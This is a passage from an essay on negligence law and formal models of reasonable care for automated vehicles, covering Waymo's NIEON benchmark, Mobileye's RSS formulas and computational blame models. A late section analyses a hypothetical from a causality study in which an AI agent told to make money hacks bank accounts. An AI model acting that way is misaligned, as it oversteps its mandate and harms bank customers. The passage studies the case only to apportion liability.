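| 30 mph | 26.8 m | 16.8 m | Avoids the car by 1.0 m |
| 40 mph | 35.8 m | 22.4 m | Hits it at about 17 mph |

A system that crashed in either of the first two cases would fail the benchmark, but the third collision would count as unpreventable. Yet a machine identical to the modelled driver, except that it started braking after half a second, would avoid that collision too. Under a benchmark based on human reactions, a crash can count as unpreventable even if a computer could easily have prevented it. This is the best argument for the higher standard that the British government rejected.

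Waymo uses a more elaborate model called NIEON. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real driver is like this, because everyone sometimes glances away from the road. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to choose one. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON removed 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

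The modelled driver's response time varies with the situation. Waymo's researchers fitted it to recordings of human drivers in crashes and near-crashes. It is measured from the moment another road user does something contrary to what an attentive driver would have expected, and the model allows longer if the evidence of danger builds up gradually. A car that slowly drifts out of its lane therefore gives the modelled driver more time than one that suddenly swerves. This is more realistic than a fixed delay, but someone has to judge when the surprise began.

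Waymo runs its software and the model through the same scenarios, mostly in simulation, and groups the results by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. The software doesn't have to beat the model in every variation, but grouping the results keeps a good overall score from hiding poor results with, say, cyclists. The tests leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately, and cover only conflicts that someone else starts. They can therefore show whether a car responded well to an emergency, but they provide little evidence about whether a more cautious driver would have avoided it.

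### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle, and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

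The figures are plausible. If both drivers brake equally hard, at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The modelled human must therefore have started braking two metres later, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

So the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph could come from a quarter of a second's delay. Reacting a tenth of a second sooner would have cut the modelled human's impact speed to under 12 mph, and reacting a tenth of a second later would have raised it to about 16 mph. An outsider would need to know when Waymo started timing the human's reaction, and why it chose that moment, before relying on the 14 mph figure.

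The starting speed matters even more. For a car that brakes steadily,

(impact speed)² = (starting speed)² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

With speeds in miles per hour, the last term for Waymo's car was 17² − 6², or 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car travelling at 15.9 mph that braked just as hard from the same point would have stopped as it reached the child.

The same is true of the human driver. If the modelled human takes one second to respond and the child appears at the same distance ahead, someone driving at 14 mph would have stopped just in time. An ordinary attentive person could therefore have done better than Waymo's car by driving three miles an hour slower. This calculation is simplified, because a different speed would also have changed where the car was when the child ran out.

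Waymo's comparison seems to give the human the same speed as its car and test only which would have braked better. That is a fair test of the car's reactions but too narrow a test of reasonable care, because a careful driver chooses a speed before anything goes wrong. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The same question would arise under the third and fourth British principles, which require a vehicle to predict hazards and adapt its driving to the road.

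Driving at 17 mph was not necessarily careless. Many careful drivers might pass a school at that speed, and investigators could find out by measuring how fast attentive people drive along the same street at drop-off time, with cars double-parked and children on the pavement. They could also consider how much slowing down would have delayed a passenger. Driving 200 metres past the school at 14 mph instead of 17 mph would have added less than six seconds to the trip.

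## Can reasonable care be written as a formula?

Negligence law leaves a jury to decide after a crash questions such as whether 17 mph was too fast outside a school, but a driverless car's software has to decide beforehand. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed a mathematical model for this, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which they present as a formal interpretation of the duty of care in tort law.

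Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model for self-driving cars, is based on the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car with traffic on all sides can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive. People therefore drive on assumptions about the worst that others might reasonably do. RSS puts numbers on those assumptions and sets out how a car must behave if they hold.

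### Three aims and five principles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their model to be sound, useful and verifiable. A sound model matches how people understand the duty of care. A useful model lets a car fit into ordinary traffic. A car that changed lanes only when no other driver had to adjust speed might be careful, but it would block traffic. A verifiable model lets engineers prove that a car follows it without tracing every distant consequence of each manoeuvre.

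The model has five principles:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, and never take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another one.

Under the third, a driver with a green light must still wait for a car that is stuck in the junction. Most driving instructors would agree with all five, but it is hard to work out what they require at a particular moment.

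### The gap behind another car

The first principle gives the simplest formula. Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. The worst case is that the front car brakes hard, the rear car takes a moment to respond, and both then brake until they stop. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's speed
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time
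- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b is the braking the rear car will at least achieve afterwards
- c is the hardest the front car will brake

During the response time, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² and its speed rises to v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily travels its speed squared, divided by twice its braking rate, before it stops. So the rear car travels another (v + aρ)² / 2b, while the front car travels only w² / 2c. The gap d between the bumpers must cover the difference:

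d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), then

d = 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25 ≈ 34.1 metres

With a response time of one second, the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

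### What the numbers decide

The algebra is uncontroversial school physics, but its answers vary widely depending on what the rear car assumes. German regulation, for instance, lets an automated vehicle assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², according to IEEE (2022), a professional body that publishes engineering standards. The table keeps both cars at 20 m/s and changes one assumption at a time.

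| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Hasuo's example values | 34.1 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Rear car will brake at 6 m/s² | 16.5 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 39.1 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 59.1 m |
| Slippery road halves both cars' braking | 62.2 m |

To show that a car was following too closely at 25 metres, a lawyer would argue that the developer should not have assumed the car would brake at 6 m/s², rather than dispute the formula itself. The developer's expert would defend that figure. They would be arguing about what a reasonable driver expects, which is the question the formula was supposed to answer.

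Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that choosing the numbers involves a trade-off. If a car assumes the worst about everyone, the model captures more of what can happen, but the car drives too defensively to be useful. They want regulators to choose the numbers.

Choosing the values for a formula such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is difficult. In one example from its developers, a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. They reject the idea that it should always keep that far back in case something stationary is hidden ahead, because people commonly drive much closer. Yet with Hasuo's example values, RSS requires about 70 metres at that speed. To reduce the gap to 45 metres, a regulator would have to assume that the rear car brakes at slightly more than 5 m/s² instead of 4.

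The fourth principle depends even more on the numbers. RSS lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not come out faster than some set speed. Imagine a car passing a parked van, with 1.5 metres between the van and the car's path. It responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². Wherever the car is when a child appears, it must be able either to stop in time or to get its front bumper past before the child reaches its path. If the child takes T seconds to cover the 1.5 metres, this is possible only up to a speed of

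2 × 8 × (T − 0.3) metres per second

For a child moving at 2 m/s, a fast walk, the limit is about 16 mph. For a child running at 3 m/s it is 7 mph, and at 5 m/s no speed is slow enough.

So RSS would turn the dispute about Waymo's speed in Santa Monica into one about how fast a car must assume hidden children run. In its account of its safety method, Mobileye concedes that the safest vehicle would crawl down a residential street with parked cars on both sides, but that no person drives like that, because society accepts some "reasonable risk" to get anywhere.

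### Danger, response and blame

RSS also has a formula for the safe sideways distance, which accounts for cars drifting towards each other. A situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so cars can drive side by side in neighbouring lanes or follow one another at a safe distance in the same lane.

When a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a "proper response", which depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If the lengthwise distance did, the rear car may move freely during its response time, as long as it doesn't exceed the assumed acceleration, and must then brake at the assumed rate until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than the assumed maximum. If the sideways distance became unsafe last, both cars must stop moving towards each other. A car is responsible for a crash if it failed to make its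 proper response.

Suppose a van overtakes a car, cuts in ten metres ahead of it and brakes, and the car runs into the back of the van. Just before the van cut in, the vehicles were too close lengthwise but safely apart sideways. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the van's driver should have stopped moving across and is responsible for the crash, even though the car hit the van from behind. If the van had moved in 60 metres ahead and slowed down afterwards, the car's driver would have had the duty to brake. Assigning responsibility this way fits most people's sense of fairness better than always blaming the driver behind.

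The fifth principle also requires a car to take evasive action when another driver fails to respond properly, if it can do so without endangering anyone else. A car that had room to brake for the swerving van and didn't would be responsible too. RSS has no rule for dividing the loss between them, whereas a jury would have to give each a percentage.

### Why nobody crashes if everybody complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user follows these rules, no collision can happen. The proof is easiest to understand for two cars in one lane.

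The two cars can collide only after the gap between them becomes unsafe, and at the moment it does, the gap is still exactly as large as the formula requires. From then on, at worst, the rear car accelerates at a for ρ seconds and then brakes at b, while the front car brakes at c. The formula already allows for this, so the rear car either gets back to a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. If it stops, it must not move off until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again.

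When there are many cars, each car works out the proper response to every neighbour separately and follows the strictest one. These responses never conflict, because RSS never requires a car to speed up to get away from a car behind it. If it did, a car with one vehicle braking ahead and another approaching fast from behind would have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

This sketch is incomplete because the formula compares only where the two cars stop, and they might collide before then. Hasuo completes the argument by going through the possible patterns of speed and showing that the distance between the cars is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. That holds only if c is larger than b, meaning that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to.

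The condition is easy to break. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher value of b for automated cars, which brake better than most people. Suppose a developer sets b at 8 for its car and c at 4 for the heavy lorry ahead, with both travelling at 20 m/s and a one-second response. The formula gives a gap of 1.25 metres. But the lorry would slow while the car was still responding, and the car would gain 7.5 metres on it before their speeds matched, so the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

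The proof also assumes that nobody brakes harder than c or responds more slowly than ρ, and that every car's brakes and sensors work. Hasuo adds that the proof leaves out freak events, such as a comet stopping the car in front.

This shows that the rules are consistent with one another and strong enough to prevent crashes, but not that they match the duty of care. A rule to stay parked would also prevent crashes if everyone obeyed it. To be sound in the legal sense, RSS must produce results that judges and jurors would agree with, and no theorem can establish that they would.

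### A crash with nobody responsible

The blame rule can fail when a vehicle is hidden. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance. A blue car has stopped in the lane ahead, hidden from the yellow car. At the last moment the red car swerves around the blue one. The yellow car cannot swerve because there is traffic beside it, and it cannot stop in time, so it hits the blue car.

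The yellow car did nothing wrong under RSS. It kept its distance from the red car, and RSS let it assume that the red car was keeping a safe distance from anything further ahead. The blue car was standing still. The red car broke the rules, but it was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can blame it.

A court would have less trouble with this case. Under negligence law, a driver can be liable for a crash without hitting anyone if his carelessness caused it, and causal models of blame can also include a driver who drove away. RSS has trouble because its rules apply to pairs of cars, and it assigns blame only within the pair that collided.

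The theorem still holds, because the red car was breaking the rules. If it had slowed for the blue car as it should have, the yellow car would have slowed too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this reasoning to extend their proof to hidden vehicles. When one vehicle hides two others from each other, it must be responding properly to both.

### Bad sensors and slippery roads

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) objects to RSS on the grounds that a car cannot keep its distance from a vehicle it hasn't noticed, and adds that rain and snow lengthen braking distances. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, found a similar problem when they tried to specify RSS precisely enough for a computer to check. The original definitions assume that every car knows every other car's exact speed at all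 times. They also let the safe gap shrink almost to nothing when the car in front is much faster. Roohi and colleagues' version uses delayed observations and always keeps a minimum distance.

To handle sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose building three sensing systems on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and treating a situation as dangerous when at least two of them detect danger. Suppose each system misses a real danger once in 100,000 hours and reports a false one equally often. If the systems fail independently, the majority result will be wrong less than once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each system for about 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole car for a billion.

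The weak point is the assumption that the systems fail independently. If bad weather made two systems 100 times more likely to fail together than by chance, the upper limit on errors would rise to about 60 per billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that cameras and lidar fail differently in bad weather, since cameras tend to miss objects and lidar tends to detect ones that aren't there. That is plausible, but the joint failures that matter are so rare that 100,000 hours of testing would be far too few to confirm it.

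Their reply about friction is simply that a regulator can set different values for wet, icy and snowy roads. The slippery road in the table nearly doubles the gap, from 34.1 to 62.2 metres. The car still has to detect that the road is slippery, and if it misses a patch of ice, it will calculate too short a gap with no indication of the error.

### When a careful driver would break the rule

The fifth principle of RSS allows some flexibility, but an evasive manoeuvre counts as legal only if it respects the car's duties to everyone else nearby and stays within the assumed limits on braking and acceleration. Suppose the assumed maximum for braking is 8 m/s², a child steps into the road, and the car could avoid her by braking at 10 m/s². RSS does not require the car to brake that hard, and forbids it if another vehicle is following too closely, because drivers behind are relying on the limit.

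Almost any careful driver would brake as hard as possible and risk a dented bumper. A court would probably excuse that. In *Tedla v. Ellman*, New York's highest court excused people who broke a traffic statute because obeying it was more dangerous. The regulator could avoid the problem by setting the maximum at the limit of what brakes can do, but then every car would always have to leave a longer gap.

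In other cases, RSS is too lenient. A front car may brake at any time for no reason, as long as it brakes no harder than the limit. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that keep stopping needlessly and getting hit from behind, and these could comply with RSS in every crash.

### The principles in logic

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated some of the RSS principles into deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, to work out what the principles imply. They had trouble even with "don't hit the car in front".

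One translation obliges the car to ensure that no collision occurs. But a car can rarely guarantee anything about the distant future, because the outcome also depends on other drivers, so it would often be in breach. If a collision became unavoidable, the duty would disappear. Another translation obliges the car only to refrain from deliberately causing a collision. That duty is easier to meet and never lapses, but a car that can no longer avoid a crash satisfies it automatically.

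Right of way was harder to formalize. Drivers may not take it, but traffic stops if no one has to give it, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a duty on drivers as a group to let someone go. Their first version of the ban on taking right of way also implied, absurdly, that a car sliding into a junction on a wet road, unable to stop, would acquire a duty to make every other driver give way. They rewrote the rule so that a car without right of way must not proceed.

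They left out the fourth and fifth principles as "too vague for formalization". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both mathematically, so this criticism applies to the principles as worded. It still matters, because the public and most lawyers will read the short versions.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also object to judging cars in pairs. A driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car hits that second car. Under RSS, the first driver is responsible only for crashes with his own car. In their logic, failing to refrain from something is the same as doing it, so they conclude that RSS permits cars to help cause accidents between other cars.

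The formal argument is narrower than that conclusion. In this logic, a car brings about a crash only if its action guarantees one, and erratic braking usually just makes a crash more likely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could also reply that the crash would not have happened if the cars behind had kept their distance. But people often don't keep their distance, and a careful driver allows for that.

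### Four models of the same careful driver

A comparison in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) suggests that different attempts to write reasonable care as a formula don't give similar results, as they should if it had one natural formula.

The researchers took traffic from drone recordings of German motorways and put four simulated drivers into it. Two came from UN Regulation 157, one a simple rule based on the time left before a collision and the other the model of a careful human driver. The third braked when both RSS distances became unsafe. The fourth, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently at the first sign of risk. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so the researchers ran each scene ten times, with starting gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle.

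| Collisions | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Car ahead brakes (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157's simple rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Regulation 157's careful driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

The largest differences are in the last column. Neither model from the regulation accounts for the car ahead still slowing down, so both start braking too late. The RSS driver allows for this and almost never crashes.

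De Gelder and Op den Camp were studying how simplified descriptions of traffic change simulation results. They say they did not evaluate how well the models really perform, so their results are not a safety ranking. Many of the starting gaps were far shorter than a careful driver would leave. The tests also counted only dangers and collisions, so unnecessary braking did not count against a model.

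But all four models are meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver, and they differ on which crashes such a driver could prevent. When the car ahead brakes, Regulation 157's careful driver crashes in 27% of the runs and the RSS driver in about 0.1%. A manufacturer whose car crashed in one of those runs could often call the collision unpreventable under Regulation 157's model, but hardly ever under RSS.

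### What the industry kept

RSS came close to becoming an industry standard. IEEE started a project to define a formal model for automated vehicles' decisions, and *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) reports that Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's parent company, led it. The working group also reviewed other models, including SFF and Rulebooks (IEEE, 2021).

The standard it published in April 2022, IEEE 2846, is much more modest. It lists the assumptions that a developer must make about other road users in common situations. For example, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard the vehicle in front will brake, and a maximum speed for pedestrians when the developer's vehicle approaches a crossing. The standard gives symbols for these limits but no values. It defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and happens at a "credible or measurable rate".

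That allows a wide range of values. The working group reviewed research on pedestrians and found speeds from about 1.5 m/s for an average walker to 12.4 m/s for a runner, roughly Usain Bolt's top speed.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) takes limits for four situations from recordings of real traffic. An IEEE guide (2025) explains how developers can choose and check their own limits.

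According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee that a vehicle is safe. It also requires no particular behavior and includes no compliance test, as *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out, so two vehicles that conform could still collide. The standard includes the proper response only as an example of what a good safety model might define. IEEE therefore kept RSS's idea of reasonable assumptions but dropped the duties that made the no-crash proof possible.

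Mobileye still uses the full model, and its *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* names RSS as one of the company's two main safety frameworks. The other includes an independent "guardian" that checks driving decisions. Hasuo describes a similar arrangement, in which a complex system drives the car while a simpler one monitors the RSS distances and takes over when they are about to become unsafe. Engineers then need to prove only that the simpler system works, which helps greatly when the complex one is a neural network that nobody fully understands. The simpler system is like the spending cap that payment software enforces no matter how sure the purchasing agent is.

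Researchers continue to adapt RSS and face the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls its safe distances "intentionally conservative". *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the rule to the spacing of air taxis, and notes that it assures safety but guarantees nothing about traffic flow.

### Rules made from a standard

RSS is a set of rules derived from a standard of care. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether someone settles the content of a norm before or after people act. Once a regulator has chosen the response times and braking rates, a car can calculate exactly what RSS requires, and an investigator with accurate records can check whether it complied. Until then, RSS is only the outline of a rule, and whoever chooses these values decides how much care is reasonable. If manufacturers choose them,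 the result is close to trade custom, which Hand refused to treat as conclusive.

Hasuo hopes that manufacturers will not be liable for a crash if their vehicle followed the principles of RSS. That would give a formula more authority than American courts usually give a safety statute, which they treat as only a minimum. It would also leave out the seriousness of a crash, which the Hand formula weighs. RSS requires the same gap behind an empty van as behind a minibus full of children.

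The method suits driving because physics determines how far a braking car will travel. A developer can't similarly calculate how much a coding agent's blog post will damage someone's reputation. Even on the road, the formula covers only the dangers someone thought to include. A car that stays 34.1 metres behind a lorry with a badly tied load may comply perfectly with RSS, but a careful driver would drop further back as soon as the load began to shift.

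## Can blame be calculated when several parties contributed?

RSS has trouble assigning blame to the red car, which swerved late and left the yellow car to hit the blue one. Computer scientists have also built more general models that can assign a degree of blame to anyone whose conduct contributed to a harm, even if no traffic rule applied.

Most of them start from a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for how each one depends on the others. For that crash, the variables could be whether the blue car had stopped in the lane, whether the red car swerved at the last moment, and whether the yellow car crashed. The yellow car crashes if the blue car has stopped and the red car swerves late. To test whether the swerve was a cause, an analyst changes that variable to "no", leaves the blue car where it was, and works through the equations again. The yellow car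 no longer crashes, so the swerve was a cause. By the same test, the blue car's stopping was also a cause, even if it stopped because its engine failed, so a driver can cause a crash without being at fault.

### Responsibility and blame

This test breaks down when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so nobody seems to have caused it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), deal with this by letting the analyst change other facts first. A party's degree of responsibility is

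1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's own conduct decides the outcome. In the 11–0 election, five other people must switch sides before one voter's choice matters, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. The scores do not have to add up to one, so a court could not use them directly as shares of the damages.

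Blame also depends on what the party knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the responsibility the party should have expected to bear, averaged over the situations it thought possible before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but no marksman knows which. The one with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have none, but each marksman's blame is 1/10.

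The definition works with any set of beliefs. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. She is blameless judged by her own beliefs, but if the danger is well documented, her blame is high judged by the beliefs she should have had. Negligence law would use the beliefs she should have had, for the same reason that the owner of the hay rick could not rely on his own best judgment.

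Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what else the party could have done. That is a large gap for negligence cases, which are mostly about precautions the defendant did not take.

### Adding the cost of doing better

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, fill this gap by comparing what the party did with each alternative it had. For each one, they calculate

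(reduction in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

and the highest result is the party's degree of blameworthiness. N sets how much the cost matters. It must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less an expensive alternative excuses the party.

Suppose a developer releases an agent without testing it, and the chance of harm is 0.10. Testing would have reduced it to 0.02 at an extra cost of 20, and N is 100. The developer's blameworthiness is (0.10 − 0.02) × (100 − 20)/100, or 0.064. If testing had cost nothing, the developer's blameworthiness would have been 0.08.

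The blameworthiness score uses inputs similar to those of the Hand formula, but it leaves out how bad the harm is. If costs and losses are in the same units, the developer is careless under Hand's test when the cost of 20 is less than 0.08 × L, or when the loss L is more than 250. The blameworthiness score is 0.064 whether the loss is 100 or 10,000. A court could choose a larger N for graver harms, but that would never raise the score above 0.08. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light with a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone could not score more than 0.01.

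The formula also measures blame for one outcome at a time. In the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that he is fully blameworthy for that one death, and use a separate definition of intention to explain why people don't condemn him. A court deciding whether he was careless would also consider the five people he saved. The score therefore can't replace a finding of breach, but it might help a court compare parties it has already found careless.

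### Two measures for moving machines

Engineers have developed measures that need less information about what the parties believed. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that learns from recorded Boston traffic how drivers share the duty to avoid a collision. The model predicts how close two cars would come in the next second if both coasted. Together, the drivers must keep that distance from shrinking too fast. Each starts with half of this duty, and a neural network adjusts the shares to suit the situation. It learned the adjustments by looking for the heaviest duties that the recorded drivers still mostly met.

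The results look sensible. A car behind has more of the duty than the car in front, and a car waiting at a junction has more than one already crossing. In 120 short simulations, a car using the learned shares broke the safety limit in 0.83% of cases, compared with 2.5% for a car that always split the duty equally. That is presumably one run against three, too few to prove much. A car that assumed the worst about everyone else did as well on safety as the car using the learned shares but covered about 6% less distance.

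Cosner and colleagues also used the model to analyse two crashes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of another car, which kept accelerating until they collided. The researchers thought the turn was irresponsible but found the accelerating driver "ultimately culpable", though they concede that this judgement is subjective. The learned shares reflect how drivers in Boston normally behave. If those drivers habitually leave too little room, the network will underestimate how much care they owe.

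George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one party narrows another's safe options. They count the ways the second party could speed up, slow down or turn without hitting anything. They then compare that number with what it would have been if the first party had made the move people expected of it:

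(options after expected move − options after actual move) / options after expected move

In one example, a robot making a U-turn cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of her safe options, so its blame score is 0.3. She slows down, which gives the robot 10% more options, so her score is −0.1.

This measure can flag conduct that RSS permits, such as needless braking. In another example, a driver who brakes lightly in front of an accelerating follower scores 0.2 for narrowing the follower's options. But the score depends on the expected move, which somebody has to choose. George and colleagues point out that standing still is normal in a supermarket aisle but dangerous in a fast lane. They also say their score measures only causal responsibility, and that blame or liability would require evidence of what the party knew and intended.

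Neither measure would be easy to apply to an agent that moves money, because both depend on the physics of moving bodies. The second also fails when two parties close in on a third from opposite sides and each blocks every way out. If either had behaved as expected, the other would still have blocked every way out, so the measure gives both a score of zero.

### When nobody's choice made a difference

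*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) shows that the blameworthiness formula can assign almost no blame to any individual for a harm the group caused. Suppose a hundred fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would barely change the chance of disaster. All of them overfish, the fish die, and each has a blameworthiness close to zero.

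Blame scores could affect how agents behave if developers build them into the agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they might incur. An agent that considered only its individual blameworthiness would overfish too.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start by assessing the group's blame. They ask how much the fishermen could have lowered the risk by coordinating, and how much effort that would have taken. The group deserves little blame if coordination was nearly impossible, perhaps because the fishermen had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. A hundred copies of one AI model would be extremely easy to coordinate, because their developer can change all of them with a single update.

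Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The parties are treated as joining the group one at a time, and each may increase the group's blameworthiness by making a better alternative possible. A party's share is its average contribution over every possible order of joining. This is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's blame, the parties' names don't affect their shares, and a party that contributes more to every group never gets a smaller share. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to accidents in which each wrongdoer's damage depends on what earlier ones did, and found that it fitted some past court decisions well.

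### An agent, its user and its developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a story that is a good test case for these models. A user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. In one version, the user leaves the system unsupervised, and the developer has skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger.

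Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a theft was 0.10 and N is 100. As before, testing would have reduced the chance to 0.02 at a cost of 20. Supervision would have reduced it to 0.04 at a cost of 10, and both together to 0.01 at a cost of 30. Testing alone scores 0.064, supervision alone 0.054, and both together 0.063. Testing alone scores highest, so the pair's joint blame is 0.064.

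If the developer joins first, it contributes 0.064 and the user adds nothing. If the user joins first, he contributes 0.054 and the developer adds 0.010. On average, the developer contributes 0.037 and the user 0.027, so the developer gets 58% of the blame and the user 42%.

The agent could also have prevented the theft by not hacking anything. If that would have removed the whole risk at no cost, the joint blame rises to 0.10. Each party's share then depends on how the court treats the agent.

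| How the court treats the agent | Developer's share | User's share | Agent's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 58% | 42% | |
| As a separate party | 23% | 18% | 59% |
| As part of the developer | 73% | 27% | |
| As part of the user | 32% | 68% | |

If the agent were treated as a separate party and each party paid only its own share, the victim would recover 41% of the loss. Letting the victim collect the full amount from either the developer or the user would avoid this shortfall, and the shares would then matter only when one of them sought repayment from the other. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines the same problem by comparing how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and after they lose that option.

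The other rows depend on whether the agent is more like the developer's employee or the user's. The formula can't be used to decide this, so it has to be settled first, and the choice changes the developer's share from 32% to 73%.

The user's share also depends on how the parties are counted. It is 27% when the agent and developer count as one party, but 18% when they count as two. People seem to react similarly. Carro and Lagnado asked participants to rate how far each party caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user had set only the harmless goal, his average rating was 51. It fell to 25 when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Adding the developer to the story also lowered the user's rating but had little effect on the AI's. Lawyers might therefore be able to shift blame just by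 describing a system as several parts.

People also judged humans and machines differently for the same act. On average, they gave an AI that chose to hack the accounts a causal rating of about 80, but gave more than 92 to a human who made the same choice after an AI told them to make money. The formula would give both the same score if the probabilities and costs were the same.

The calculation also assigns a share of the blame to everyone who could have reduced the risk, even someone who behaved reasonably. If a careful user would not have watched the agent all day, a user who didn't was not negligent and owes nothing. The court would have to exclude that user before dividing the blame.

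### What a court would have to supply

The arithmetic is easy once someone supplies the inputs, but small changes to them can greatly change the result. This table covers the developer alone again, changing one input at a time.

| Input | Developer's blameworthiness |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.064 |
| A free alternative would have worked as well as testing | 0.080 |
| The developer should have put the risk without testing at 0.30 | 0.224 |
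| Testing would have reduced the risk only to 0.08 | 0.016 |
| N is 25 | 0.016 |
| N is 1,000 | 0.078 |

Calculating blame starts with listing the precautions each party could have taken, because an omitted precaution cannot add to anyone's blame. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) propose mapping which people and organisations were responsible for each safety task, and they tried this on the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018. Such a map would help a court find precautions that others could have taken before the last person had a chance to intervene.

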